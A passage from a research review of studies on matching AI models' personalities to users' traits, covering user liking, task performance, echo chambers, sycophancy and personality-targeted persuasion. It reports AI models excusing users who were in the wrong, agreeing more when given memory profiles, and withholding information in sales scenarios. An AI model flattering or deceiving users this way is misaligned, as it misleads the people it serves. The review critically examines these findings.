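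Eder and colleagues interpret these results as complementarity, but the evidence supports only half of that hypothesis. Introverts clearly rated the reserved assistant lower. Complementarity also predicts that extraverts would prefer the reserved assistant, but their preference was inconsistent and too small to distinguish from zero.

The reason introverts reacted this way is uncertain. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts find it hard to carry a conversation when the assistant is quiet too. If so, introverts should have sent fewer messages to the reserved assistant, but the number of messages didn't depend on whether the assistant's personality matched the user's. The researchers also suggest that people have grown used to outgoing chatbots, but that wouldn't explain why only introverts gave the reserved assistant lower ratings.

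A third explanation is that the prompts changed more than the assistant's extraversion. When the model filled in the personality inventory itself, the outgoing version scored the maximum 5.00 on extraversion and the reserved version 1.27, both more extreme than almost any human. The outgoing version was also more agreeable, conscientious and open, and less prone to negative emotion. Introverts who got the reserved assistant may have minded that it was less agreeable and less conscientious.

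People rated an assistant that shared their opinion higher for competence, trust, warmth, satisfaction and persuasiveness, as expected if people prefer assistants similar to themselves. They also saw it as more like themselves. The effect of matching opinions was at least twice as large as the effect of matching extraversion, and in the opposite direction. Anyone who tests personality alignment with real users therefore has to check what else the fitting changed. If an assistant fitted to a person's traits also takes on some of that person's opinions, users may like it for the opinions.

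The conversations also moved participants' opinions towards the assistant's side, by about 0.2 points on average on a five-point scale, whether the assistant was outgoing or reserved. Participants moved further after talking with an assistant that disagreed with them, even though they found it less persuasive. Part of that pattern may be a statistical artefact, because people who give a strong answer once tend to give a slightly milder one the next time, whatever happens in between. This drift brings them closer to an assistant that disagrees with them and further from one that agrees. The experiment had no group that answered the questions twice without a debate, so the drift can't be separated from the assistant's influence.

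### Forty minutes of work with a randomly assigned personality

Ratings after five minutes of talk are weak evidence of whether a pair gets work done. *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2025) measured the work itself. In October 2024, Ju and Aral paired 1,258 Americans with an AI agent based on GPT-4o for 40 minutes to make display ads for a think tank's year-end report. The agent saw the same screen as the person and could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images, but only the person could submit an ad. Participants weren't told until afterwards whether their partner was a person or an AI.

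The agent's prompt made it high or low on each of the five traits, at random and independently, which gives 32 personalities. The pairs produced 7,266 ads, and 1,168 other people rated the ads' text, their images and how likely they would be to click. Ju and Aral then analysed the results with an equation like Eder and colleagues', but with all five traits on each side:

quality = Σ *β*ₕ*H*ₕ + Σ *β*ₐ*A*ₐ + ΣΣ *β*ₕₐ*H*ₕ*A*ₐ

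*H*ₕ is the person's score on trait *h*, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. *A*ₐ is 1 if the prompt made the agent high on trait *a* and 0 if it made the agent low. Each of the 25 coefficients *β*ₕₐ measures how the effect of agent trait *a* changes with human trait *h*. The coefficient for human extraversion and agent conscientiousness is −0.67, so the effect of making the agent conscientious is 0.67 lower, on the model's scale, for the most extraverted person possible than for the least extraverted. This could equally be reported as a relative benefit for introverts.

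These are the pairings that stayed significant after a correction for running many tests:

| Person high in | Agent high in | Result for the ads |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Conscientiousness | Worse text, images and click likelihood (overall −0.39 SD) |
| Extraversion | Extraversion | Better text |
| Conscientiousness | Agreeableness | Worse text (overall −0.29 SD) |
| Conscientiousness | Conscientiousness or openness | Better text and images |
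| Openness | Conscientiousness | Better text |
| Openness | Agreeableness | Worse text |
| Agreeableness | Extraversion | Worse text |
| Agreeableness | Openness | Worse images |
| Neuroticism | Conscientiousness | Lower click likelihood (overall −0.26 SD) |

(SD stands for standard deviation. Ju and Aral don't make clear whether conscientious and open agents each improved both text and images for conscientious people.)

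The overall effects look large because they are differences between people at opposite ends of a trait. Two users a quarter of the extraversion scale apart would differ by only about 0.1 SD in how much a conscientious agent hurt their ads.

Pairing had much less effect on how the collaboration felt. After the task, participants answered 35 questions about communication, effort, mutual support and similar matters, and none of the 25 pairings reliably changed their answers. Their own traits did affect the answers, with conscientious and agreeable people reporting better teamwork whatever agent they had. Someone paired with an agent that made their ads worse would probably not have noticed, so an assistant that users rate highly doesn't necessarily help them work.

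Ju and Aral also used a language model to label the chats to see why the three worst pairings went wrong. In each, the agent questioned or resisted the person slightly less, and took direction slightly more, than an agent prompted to be low on the same trait. They suggest these agents may have been too compliant. That would fit the agreeable agents but is odd for the conscientious ones, since one might expect a conscientious colleague to point out mistakes.

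The analysis calls for caution. The ten-item questionnaire measured each trait with only two statements, so by the Spearman-Brown estimate about two thirds of the variation in its scores is noise. The prompts also had only a small effect on the agent's behaviour. When Ju and Aral counted features such as exclamation marks and requests for permission in its messages, the high and low versions of each trait differed by just 0.12 to 0.17 SD. It is surprising that such a small difference in manner, combined with a rough measure of the person, changed ad quality by up to 0.39 SD.

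One possible reason is that the ad-quality analysis treats each rating as a separate observation, although the agent's personality varied only between participants. With at least three ratings per ad, each participant's ads received about 17 ratings on average, and ratings of the same person's ads resemble each other. The article's description of the models includes no adjustment for this. If ratings of one participant's ads correlated by just 0.1, the true standard errors would be about 1.6 times as large as those reported, and a P-value of 0.01 would become about 0.11. The teamwork analysis has one observation per person, so it avoids this problem, and it found no pairing effects. Some of the pairing effects in the table may therefore be false positives.

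The last stage was a field experiment on the social network X, where 1,152 of the ads ran in early 2025. Ads with better-rated text got more clicks (7.0% more for each standard deviation), and ads with better-rated images cost less per click. Ju and Aral multiply 7.0% by 0.39 to estimate that avoiding the worst pairing would raise the click-through rate by about 2.7%. This estimate combines two separate results instead of directly comparing ads from well-paired and badly paired teams, and it assumes that a change in overall quality has the same effect as a change in text quality.

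The authors also have a commercial interest in the result. They founded a company that sells AI personalization services, which they disclose.

### What a measured trait can tell a developer

Ju and Aral assigned traits to their agents at random, but neither they nor Eder and colleagues could assign traits such as extraversion to their human participants. This limits what either experiment can show about who benefits from which assistant.

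The agents were assigned at random, so the people who got a conscientious agent differed only by chance from those who got a careless one. Any difference between the two groups' ads that is too large to be chance must come from the prompt. This also holds within a subgroup, so if extraverts made worse ads with a conscientious agent than with a careless one, the prompt caused the drop.

Ju and Aral could not randomly assign extraversion, so the extraverts and introverts in the sample may differ in other ways that affect the results. Suppose, for illustration, that the extraverts had used chatbots more. If the agent's conscientiousness hurt experienced chatbot users, who didn't need its thoroughness, the results would show the harm among extraverts even if extraversion had nothing to do with it. Ju and Aral did find that experience with AI changed how the agent's personality affected ad quality.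 They describe their pairing results as causal for the agent's trait and descriptive for the person's.

A developer choosing an assistant for Ruth could still use a descriptive result, because it's enough to know that people with her scores tend to do better with a certain kind. But a rule based on that result is only reliable for people like those in the experiment. If the cause was experience with chatbots, the rule would fail in a population where introverts are the heavy users, and it would go out of date as everyone gained experience. In that case, it would also be simpler to ask people how much they use chatbots than to have them rate 120 statements about their character.

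It would be wrong to tell a user that a certain assistant suits them because they are extraverted. To support that claim, an experiment would have to change how extraverted the person is. Since researchers can't do that, they can only measure the other characteristics that go with extraversion and adjust for them.

### Negotiations and half-truths

*Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations in which the AI works partly against the user, whereas in the experiments above it was either a debating partner or a colleague on the same side. In two scenarios, the person negotiated a salary and a starting date with an AI hiring manager. In the other three, the AI had a reason to hide something. For example, a sales agent had an incentive to sell a product without mentioning that it might not suit the customer.

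Cohen and colleagues first ran the scenarios as 2,000 conversations between GPT-4o agents, with one agent playing a human who was high or low in extraversion and agreeableness. They then ran them with 290 real people in the human role and measured the same two traits with a questionnaire. The AI varied in warmth, expertise, adaptability, grasp of the other side's thinking, and transparency, which meant whether it sometimes displayed its own reasoning.

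In the simulated job negotiations, the user's personality was the strongest influence. Extraverted simulated candidates had warmer conversations, and agreeable ones got worse deals. With real people, the AI's attributes, above all transparency, mattered more than personality, which had mostly weak effects. Extraverted candidates did somewhat better in the negotiations, but in a scenario about a health agency that downplayed travel restrictions, extraversion was associated with worse results.

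The finding that users' personalities mattered little is tentative. An effect of agreeableness would have been hard to detect among the 290 real participants because, split at the midpoint of the scale, 265 scored high and only 25 scored low. One scenario had just two low scorers. The simulations had equal numbers of both by design. Each combination of scenario and AI version had about 12 real participants, and the method Cohen and colleagues used doesn't produce significance tests for individual effects.

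The study didn't match the AI's personality to the user's, so it doesn't show whether a match would have helped. It is still relevant to developers who test matched assistants on simulated users because doing so is cheap. A prompt such as "you are highly extraverted" probably produces a simpler and more consistent extravert than a real one. A developer who relied on simulations could conclude that users' traits matter a great deal, and then find that real users care more about what the assistant does.

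Transparency had mixed results. When the AI showed its reasoning, a language model acting as judge often rated the conversation as more truthful, but participants rated the AI as less truthful, presumably because they had read that it was holding something back. Transparency lowered the points scored in the negotiation where one side's gain was exactly the other's loss, and raised them in the less competitive one. Whether users would welcome a transparent assistant therefore depended on whether it was on their side, which cannot be determined from a questionnaire about the user.

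### Predicting which assistant a person would choose

Companies already let people choose an assistant's personality. Ju and Aral mention that OpenAI offered GPT-5 with personalities called Default, Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, and Eder and colleagues mention that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had three styles. If users' traits predicted these choices well, companies could use a personality inventory to select the right preset for a new user.

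None of these experiments directly tested whether people's trait profiles predict which assistant they choose. They assigned assistants at random because people who choose one assistant differ in other ways from people who choose another. A study of this question would have to record people's trait profiles, let them use several personality presets, and see whether the profiles predicted which preset they kept.

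Eder and colleagues' ratings give a rough idea of how well matching on extraversion would work. Together, the assistant's extraversion, the person's extraversion and the combination of the two explained 1.0% of the variation in competence ratings, 0.9% for trust and 2.8% for satisfaction. The corresponding figures for opinions were also small, at 3.9%, 4.9% and 3.0%.

The largest gap is in satisfaction among introverts. If one introvert talks to the outgoing assistant and another to the reserved one, the first will be more satisfied about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Giving every introvert the outgoing assistant would therefore be the right choice a little more often than not. A full five-trait profile might do better, but Ruth would learn more about her own preference by trying both assistants for a few minutes than from any of these averages.

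### Liking and performance, trait by trait

The table compares the findings of the two large experiments. "Liking" refers to ratings of the assistant, and "performance" refers to the quality of the ads.

| Trait | Liking | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Introverts preferred an outgoing assistant, and extraverts had no clear preference | An outgoing agent helped extraverts' text more than introverts' |
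| Conscientiousness | Not varied separately | A conscientious agent helped conscientious people and hurt extraverted and anxious ones |
| Agreeableness | Not varied separately | An agreeable agent hurt conscientious and open people's text, and there was no reported gain from matching |
| Openness | Not varied separately | An open agent helped conscientious people and hurt agreeable people's images, and there was no reported gain from matching |
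| Neuroticism | Not varied separately | No reported effect of an anxious agent on anyone in particular |

Extraversion is the only trait with evidence both for and against matching, which comes from two experiments. In one, introverts rated an outgoing assistant higher than a reserved one, while extraverts rated the two about equally. In the other, an outgoing agent improved the text of extraverts' ads more than that of introverts' ads. A developer who wanted an introvert to enjoy the conversation would therefore choose an outgoing assistant. A developer who wanted the introvert to write better ads would have less reason to choose one, although outgoing agents produced somewhat better text on average across all users. The conflict may come from differences in the experiments' models, tasks and questionnaires, but it is also possible that people do their best work with assistants other than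 the ones they like most.

Ju and Aral conclude that neither similarity nor difference explains which pairings work, but this slightly understates the evidence for similarity. Only five of their 25 pairings compare the same trait in the person and the agent. Two of these five helped, for extraversion and conscientiousness, and none did reliable harm. The other 20 combine different traits, such as an extraverted person with a conscientious agent. Different traits are not opposites, so neither hypothesis predicts the effects of these pairings, which include the largest effect in the study.

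Pairing one trait in the user with a different trait in the assistant is closer to accommodation than to mirroring. If a conscientious person writes worse text with an agreeable agent, a developer could give that person an agent that objects more often, however agreeable the person is. A developer who matched trait profiles would miss this, because they would set each of the assistant's traits based only on the same trait in the user.

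The case for matching is strongest for conscientiousness. Ruth's ads would probably improve with an orderly agent, both because she is conscientious and because she is not extraverted. On average, though, conscientious agents made ad text worse, especially for extraverts and anxious people. It is harder to say whether a careless person should get a careless assistant. The equation implies that such a person gains less from an orderly agent than Ruth does, but it doesn't follow that they would gain from one that makes mistakes.

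Matching seemed least sensible for neuroticism from the start. Ju and Aral's results give no reason to build an anxious assistant, since none of the significant pairings involves an agent prompted to be anxious. But they don't show that an anxious assistant would be harmless, because the prompt barely changed how the agent wrote, the task was making advertisements, and the experiment didn't measure well-being, which an anxious assistant would be most likely to affect.

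## Evidence on echo chambers and agreement with the user

In their ethics statement, Zhu and colleagues warn that personality alignment could create "psychological filter bubbles and echo chambers". An assistant that always matches its user's traits may narrow the range of perspectives the user encounters, and they worry most about people high in neuroticism or low in openness. They add that the assistant might validate manipulative tendencies or excessive self-focus in users high in Machiavellianism or narcissism. They give no evidence for these effects.

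The warning covers three effects, and each needs different evidence. Users may hear fewer views than they otherwise would, they may hear their own views confirmed, or they may have their habits confirmed, as when an assistant tells a vengeful person that getting even was reasonable. One effect can occur without the others. For example, Ruth's assistant could set out every side of a tax debate and still agree, week after week, that she was right to stay at home.

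### What matching traits could do without matching opinions

The most direct effect of trait matching is to confirm the user's habits, because a trait is largely a habit of reacting. For example, an assistant matched to a vengeful user is unlikely to question that user's desire for revenge.

Matching could also narrow what the user hears. An assistant low in openness would presumably recommend familiar books and conventional solutions, even if it had no political opinions. To test this, researchers would have to give people low in openness either a similar or a more open assistant and count the ideas they encountered over several weeks. None of the studies below did this.

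Matching an assistant to a user's personality traits could lead it to confirm their opinions in two ways, even though a trait like introversion doesn't imply a position on taxes. First, a very agreeable assistant may agree with whatever the user says. Second, one of the six facets of openness in Johnson's questionnaire is liberalism, with statements about voting for liberal or conservative candidates and being tough on crime, so a model fitted to a person's individual answers may reflect some of that person's politics. Users would probably like the result, since Eder and colleagues found that people trusted an assistant more when it shared their opinions.

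### One-sided questions in conversational search

*Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) reports the best-known experiments on chatbots and echo chambers, which date from the first year of chat-based search. The experiments varied the search tool and then its opinion, but never its personality. In the first, 115 Americans researched a disputed topic, such as forgiving student debt, and wrote a short essay. Some used an ordinary search page, and others used a GPT-4 chatbot instructed to stay neutral. Both tools drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents.

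The chatbot users asked more one-sided questions than people using ordinary search. Sharma and colleagues took the share of each person's queries that favoured their existing view and subtracted the share that went against it. The difference averaged 1.5 percentage points for ordinary search and 15 to 16 points for the chatbot. People asked only three or four questions each, so the gap is about half a question per person. This measure may also exaggerate the contrast, because people using ordinary search select much of what they read by choosing which links to open, and they opened more links that agreed with them (4.5 against 3.3). The chatbot users didn't write more one-sided essays or report a larger change of opinion, but they favoured an article on their own side over an opposing one more strongly than the search users did.

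In the second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave another 148 people a chatbot slanted towards or against their existing view. It was instructed to favour one side and drew on documents that either supported that side or were neutral.

| Measure | Chatbot on the user's side | Neutral chatbot | Chatbot against the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus of queries favouring own view | 43 points | 16 points | 12 points |
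| Surplus of essay sentences favouring own view | 52 points | 35 points | 16 points |
| Shift towards own original side (six-point scale) | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Extra agreement with the article on own side (five-point scale) | 2.44 | 1.84 | 1.51 |

The effect on queries is large and very unlikely to be due to chance, while the shift in opinion is small and only borderline significant. The neutral column reuses participants from the first experiment, so Sharma and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the neutral and slanted versions at the same time. This slightly weakens comparisons between the two.

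Users also rated the chatbot that shared their political slant as hardly more biased than the neutral one, but they did notice a slant against them. If an assistant matched to its user's personality picked up the user's politics by accident, user complaints would be an unreliable way to find out.

The experiment is relevant to matching an assistant's personality to the user's only if matching also changes the assistant's opinions. It can't support the claim that shared traits alone narrow the range of views people hear.

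### Agreeable personas

Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, varied the personality of AI models but tested them without human users. They wrote 275 character descriptions, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and had 13 small open models play each one. The models first rated each character on 40 agreeableness statements, then responded in character to 4,950 prompts in which a user states an opinion and asks for agreement. A program scored each reply as agreeing, disagreeing or partly agreeing.

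In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed with the user more often. The correlation was strongest in Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.87. (The abstract also mentions a difference of 2.33 standard deviations between agreeable and disagreeable characters, but the largest in the results is 1.28.)

Despite the correlation of 0.87, giving Llama 3.1 8B a character lowered its agreement score from 0.36 to an average of 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. Judging by the reported effect size, the more agreeable half of the characters scored only about 0.08 higher than the other half, so they still agreed far less than the plain assistant. The same was true on average in all nine models where agreeableness mattered. Shah and colleagues suggest that a character gives the model a stable reference point. Alternatively, the scoring program, which looked for keywords and set patterns, may have missed agreement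 that characters expressed in unusual ways.

If these results carry over to fitted assistants, trait matching would give agreeable people an assistant that contradicts them less, and quarrelsome people one that contradicts them more. Zhu and colleagues worry about a different group, defined by neuroticism and openness. Contradicting agreeable people less would also be odd, because people who dislike conflict are probably the least likely to ask for a second opinion.

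### What a stored profile does to advice

Commercial assistants increasingly keep notes about their users, which resembles personality alignment by prompting. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied the effects of such notes. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked a chatbot their ordinary questions, about 90 each. The researchers then added either the student's conversations or a memory profile distilled from them to the prompts of five models. They varied only this personalization and didn't give the assistants a personality or an opinion.

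The models then judged ten everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. Jain and colleagues counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The table gives the rate without any context and the percentage-point change when the model had each kind of information.

| Model | No context | With past conversations | With memory profile |
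|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

In three models, the profile had a larger effect than the conversations behind it, even though it is much shorter. Jain and colleagues suspect this is because the profile came with an instruction to personalize. That would be a problem for personality alignment by prompting, which needs such an instruction. Extra text alone also contributes, since random conversations unrelated to the student raised agreement by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama.

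The exact increases are uncertain. The regression has separate terms for men, liberals and liberal men. If Jain and colleagues coded these terms as they describe, the figures in the table apply to students who were neither men nor liberals, a group of only eight out of 38. The terms for the other groups weren't significant, but with so few people, only large differences would have reached significance. Newer models have since replaced all five in the study.

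Jain and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to describe each student's personality from the conversations, and the students rated the descriptions for accuracy. These ratings had no significant link with how often a model took the student's side. Most students rated the descriptions as at least somewhat accurate, so there was little variation with which to detect a link. Still, this is the most direct evidence on whether knowing a user's traits makes a model more agreeable.

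The results for politics were different. The two models also explained ten policy issues, and the students rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views on a four-point scale. Adding a student's conversations made no reliable difference overall. But ratings were 0.20 points higher for Claude and 0.12 higher for GPT 4.1 Mini with each one-step improvement in how well the model had guessed the student's politics. So these models echoed political views when they could infer them. A personality inventory with statements about voting would make that easier.

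### Being told that one was right

Jain and colleagues measured only what the models wrote. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on people, so their work is the best evidence on what happens when an assistant confirms a user's habits. They varied whether the assistant endorsed the user's conduct and, in one experiment, its tone, but they didn't match the assistant's personality to the user's.

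AI assistants readily endorse users' conduct even when they haven't been matched to the user's personality. Across 11 models, Cheng and colleagues found that the assistant excused the user in 51% of the Reddit disputes where readers had blamed the user. The models also approved of 47% of statements describing possibly harmful acts, such as deceiving someone or behaving irresponsibly. Cheng and colleagues (2026) published an extended version in *Science* under the same title, reporting that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did overall. The extended version also reported three experiments with 2,405 people.

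The 2025 version describes two of these experiments in detail. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues had instructed the model to treat the participants' actions either as reasonable and moral or as unreasonable and immoral. The table shows the difference approval made on seven-point scales.

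| Outcome | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.45 | −0.49 |

People also rated the approving replies as about 9% better and said they were more likely to use the assistant again. They called the approving assistant "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. As in the search experiment, users didn't recognize a bias in their own favour.

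Neither of these two experiments included a neutral assistant, so the comparison is harsher than it needs to be for judging an ordinary one. Part of the difference may come from people responding to condemnation. In the live experiment, nobody knew who was at fault, so some people who came away feeling justified may have been justified. The imagined disputes avoid this problem because the Reddit readers had blamed the person in each.

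In these experiments, Cheng and colleagues also gave all participants a ten-item Big Five questionnaire and found that no trait reliably changed the effect of the approving assistant. This is weak evidence against the idea that people high in neuroticism or low in openness are especially vulnerable, because such a short questionnaire could easily miss a moderate difference between personalities.

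### A congenial assistant with unwelcome news

Someone could accept all of this and still favour a matched assistant. People often dismiss criticism from a stranger that they would listen to from a friend, so an assistant that felt familiar might be best placed to tell a user that they had behaved badly or that the evidence was against them.

Older research on news and search gives this argument some support. Sharma and colleagues review designs that first show people information they agree with, or that point out common ground with the other side. These designs led people to read more opposing material, but often only those already inclined to seek out different views. If that inclination is similar to openness, the designs were least helpful to the people Zhu and colleagues worry about.

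Cheng and colleagues' experiment with imagined disputes comes closer to a direct test. They gave half the replies a machine-like tone and the other half the tone of a close friend. With the machine-like tone, people trusted the approving assistant's morals more than the critical one's, by about 0.61 points on an eight-point scale. The friendly tone reduced that gap by 0.63 points, so people seem to have trusted the morals of the friendly critical assistant about as much as those of the friendly approving one. This assumes that both figures come from the same regression, and the second has a wide margin of error.

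People trusted the friendly critic more, but the friendly tone didn't change how they judged their own conduct. This supports only the part of the argument about trust, and it comes from a single reply in an imagined situation. People might accept more criticism from an assistant that had been right about other things for months.

The tone was also friendly whatever the reader's personality. Introverts in Eder and colleagues' study trusted the reserved assistant less, which conflicts with the assumption behind matching that people like an assistant similar to themselves. If warmth makes criticism easier to take, a developer could make the assistant warm for everyone, without matching.

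### A score for diversity

Zhu and colleagues propose two safeguards against echo chambers. One would monitor conversations and weaken the alignment when it seemed to reinforce extreme or harmful behaviour. The other would mix in alternative viewpoints, guided by a score that "weighs alignment accuracy against content diversity". They give no formula for the score and leave building both systems to future work. None of the experiments above tested either safeguard.

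The simplest version of such a score would be

*S* = *c* − *w* · *A*

where *A* is the Aligned Score (lower is better), *c* is the share of the main positions on an issue that the assistant's replies mention, and *w* is a weight. Suppose one assistant has an Aligned Score of 0.9 and mentions one of four positions, while another scores 1.0 and mentions three. The second gains 0.5 on diversity and loses 0.1*w* on alignment, so it wins whenever *w* is below 5. The choice of assistant depends entirely on *w*, and nothing in PAPI helps a developer set it.

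It also isn't clear that a higher Aligned Score has to mean less diversity. The score comes from ticked boxes, while diversity is a property of what the assistant writes about the world. The two conflict if the assistant imitates Ruth, because she wouldn't list four positions on taxes. But an assistant that mirrors her traits could be as brisk and orderly as she is and still list them, and one that accommodates her could choose the order and length that suit her.

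Measuring *c* is harder than defining it. Someone has to decide which positions count, or the assistant could improve its score by adding crank theories. The count should cover weeks of conversation, since a single reply can reasonably take one side, and it should give little credit for views the user already knows. Users may also not take in a view that the assistant mentions. Sharma and colleagues' opposing chatbot was a crude form of the remedy. It made people's essays more balanced, but their questions stayed about as one-sided as with the neutral version. In the first experiment, chatbot users spent an average of 117 seconds reading replies that agreed with them and 79 seconds reading those that didn't.

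Counting positions would also miss cases where the assistant confirms a user's habits. A manipulative user who asks whether it was all right to mislead a colleague doesn't need a survey of opinion on honesty. A more useful measure might be whether the reply mentions the other person or their perspective, which an evaluator could check automatically. In a side analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that approving replies were much less likely to do so.

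Jain and colleagues suggest that the monitoring system compare each personalized reply with the one the same model gives without any context. If only the personalized reply excuses the user, the profile is probably responsible, and a developer using activation steering could reduce the steering strength. The comparison would miss any flattery that appears in both replies. In the researchers' tests, the models without any context already took the user's side in 30% to 73% of cases.

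## Evidence on manipulation with personality profiles

A trait profile can also help someone persuade a user, for instance to buy a product or vote for a candidate. If users did trust a matched assistant more, a seller would benefit from that trust too.

### Tailored messages and similar speakers

A persuader who has Ruth's profile could use it to customize the message, which *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* describes as adapting the arguments to the target's characteristics, values or beliefs. A furniture seller might tell Ruth how many drawers a desk has and leave out how it would impress her guests. Whatever the seller is like, this could make the message more persuasive by giving her reasons she cares about.

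The persuader could instead change the speaker. An assistant that mirrors Ruth's personality could give her the same reasons it gives everyone, in the hope that she would believe it more readily. AI systems can do this easily. *Artificial Influence* (2023) notes that such systems can play different roles, and that people may then assume they have the qualities of the role.

There is little evidence that a speaker is more persuasive when their personality resembles the listener's. In Eder and colleagues' experiment, matching the user's extraversion lowered trust and didn't make the assistant seem more persuasive. The trials below tested tailored messages or AI persuasion in general. None matched the speaker's personality to the listener's, so even a strong result for tailored advertising would not show that an assistant that mirrors the user is more persuasive.

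### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation is influence that gets around a person's judgement, for example by deceiving them, hiding what is being done to them, or exploiting a weakness that stops them thinking clearly. Open persuasion gives people reasons they can check, from a source whose aim they can see. The boundary between the two is disputed, but on this definition a message can be very effective without being manipulative, and tricking someone into exercising is manipulative even if the exercise is good for them.

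Tailoring isn't manipulative in itself, since a good doctor explains a treatment differently to an engineer and to a frightened child. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* calls it "arguably a manipulative tactic" to match messages to people's personality without their awareness or control. On that view, the problem is secrecy. Exploiting a weakness is a separate problem, because an anxious customer may know exactly what a salesperson is doing and still panic.

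### Facebook advertising by personality

Cambridge Analytica, a company that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, made this kind of targeting notorious. According to *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, the company's chief executive promoted its supposed success at swaying voters by inferring their traits from online behaviour and exploiting their vulnerabilities. Advertising research provided better evidence than this sales pitch.

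Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, ran three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached over 3.5 million people. They chose audiences by the pages people had liked, not by a personality inventory, because some likes are more common among extraverts or among people high in openness. They then wrote ads for each end of the trait. Matched ads got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or untailored ones. The purchase figure comes from a beauty retailer's campaign that reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases, about one for every 8,000 people.

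In a published reply, other researchers objected that Facebook had not assigned users to ads at random. The same person could see both versions, and the platform showed each ad to the users it expected to respond. If Facebook's software showed the matched ad to keener shoppers than the mismatched ad, the matched ad would sell more even if its wording made no difference.

Matz and colleagues thought it extremely unlikely that this could explain a consistent pattern across several studies with different methods. They also encouraged others to repeat the tests with Facebook's newer tools for comparing ads. But as *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) explains, even with those tools the platform uses each ad's content to decide which users see it, so the comparison mixes the effect of the ad with the effect of the audience. For the same reason, the 2017 campaigns can't show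 how much of the gain came from matching the message to personality.

### Ads that ChatGPT wrote for a trait

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, tested whether a language model could write the tailored ads. They ran seven small studies with 1,788 people in total, using OpenAI models that are now several generations old. In the first studies, the model wrote one ad for people high in a trait and another for people low in it, and participants rated which ad was more effective. The table shows how many standard deviations stronger the preference for the "high" ad was for each standard deviation increase in the trait.

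| Trait | iPhone ads, 120 people | iPhone ads, 471 people | Sneaker ads, 192 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Agreeableness | −0.17 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

Matz and colleagues left out neuroticism because calm messages appeal to anxious and calm people alike. That is reasonable for selling phones, but it means they never tested ads written to alarm people who are easily alarmed, which is the case that matters most for manipulation.

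Some participants in the 471-person study were told that an AI had written the ads, and others were told that it had also tailored them to personality. Neither disclosure reliably weakened the effect. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports a similar result for political messages. If tailoring is manipulative because it is secret, a disclosed ad counts as open persuasion, but disclosure doesn't seem to make customers any harder to influence.

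Only the last of the seven studies compared tailored ads with ordinary ones. ChatGPT wrote ads for 297 people whose Big Five scores the researchers already had. Each tailored ad targeted whichever of three traits was most unusual in that person. For careless people, the ad for a weekend in Rome included the line "who cares about schedules and plans?" People whose first Rome ad was tailored said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people whose first Rome ad was generic. The reported interval is wide, about $5 to $230 when converted to dollars. For sneakers, the difference was $5 and could have been due to chance.

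None of the participants in these studies paid for anything. In another of the studies, 320 people each saw a single iPhone ad. Matching the ad to their extraversion improved their rating of it but not the price they said they would pay. Using a full profile also didn't seem to help. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT several traits at once, it wrote a separate sentence for each, so they went back to using one trait. Newer models could probably combine the traits better.

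### Debates with an opponent who has personal data

In a conversation, the persuader can also respond to what the person says. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued a randomly assigned side for about ten minutes against either another participant or GPT-4. Half of the human opponents and half of the GPT-4 opponents received six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. They received no information about personality traits.

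The researchers measured the odds that a person agreed more with the opponent's side after the debate, relative to people who debated a human with no data about them.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without data | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| Human with personal data | −16% | −42% to +23% |

The 81% combines the effect of personalization with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4, though people often attribute all of it to personalization. Dividing 1.81 by 1.22 gives the effect of personalization alone, an increase in the odds of about 49%. That difference is only just significant (*P* = 0.04), with 150 debates in each of the two groups. Small studies can detect only large effects, so the effects they do detect tend to be overestimated.

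Salvi and colleagues found no clear difference in writing style between GPT-4's debates with and without personal data about its opponent. They suspect it used the data to choose which issues to raise. Their human debaters appealed to similarity with their opponent more often than GPT-4 did, but this didn't make them more persuasive. This is weak evidence about whether similar speakers are more persuasive, because the debaters chose their own approach. Salvi and colleagues expect that adding personality traits would strengthen the effect of personalization, but they didn't test this.

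### Personalization beside other ways to persuade

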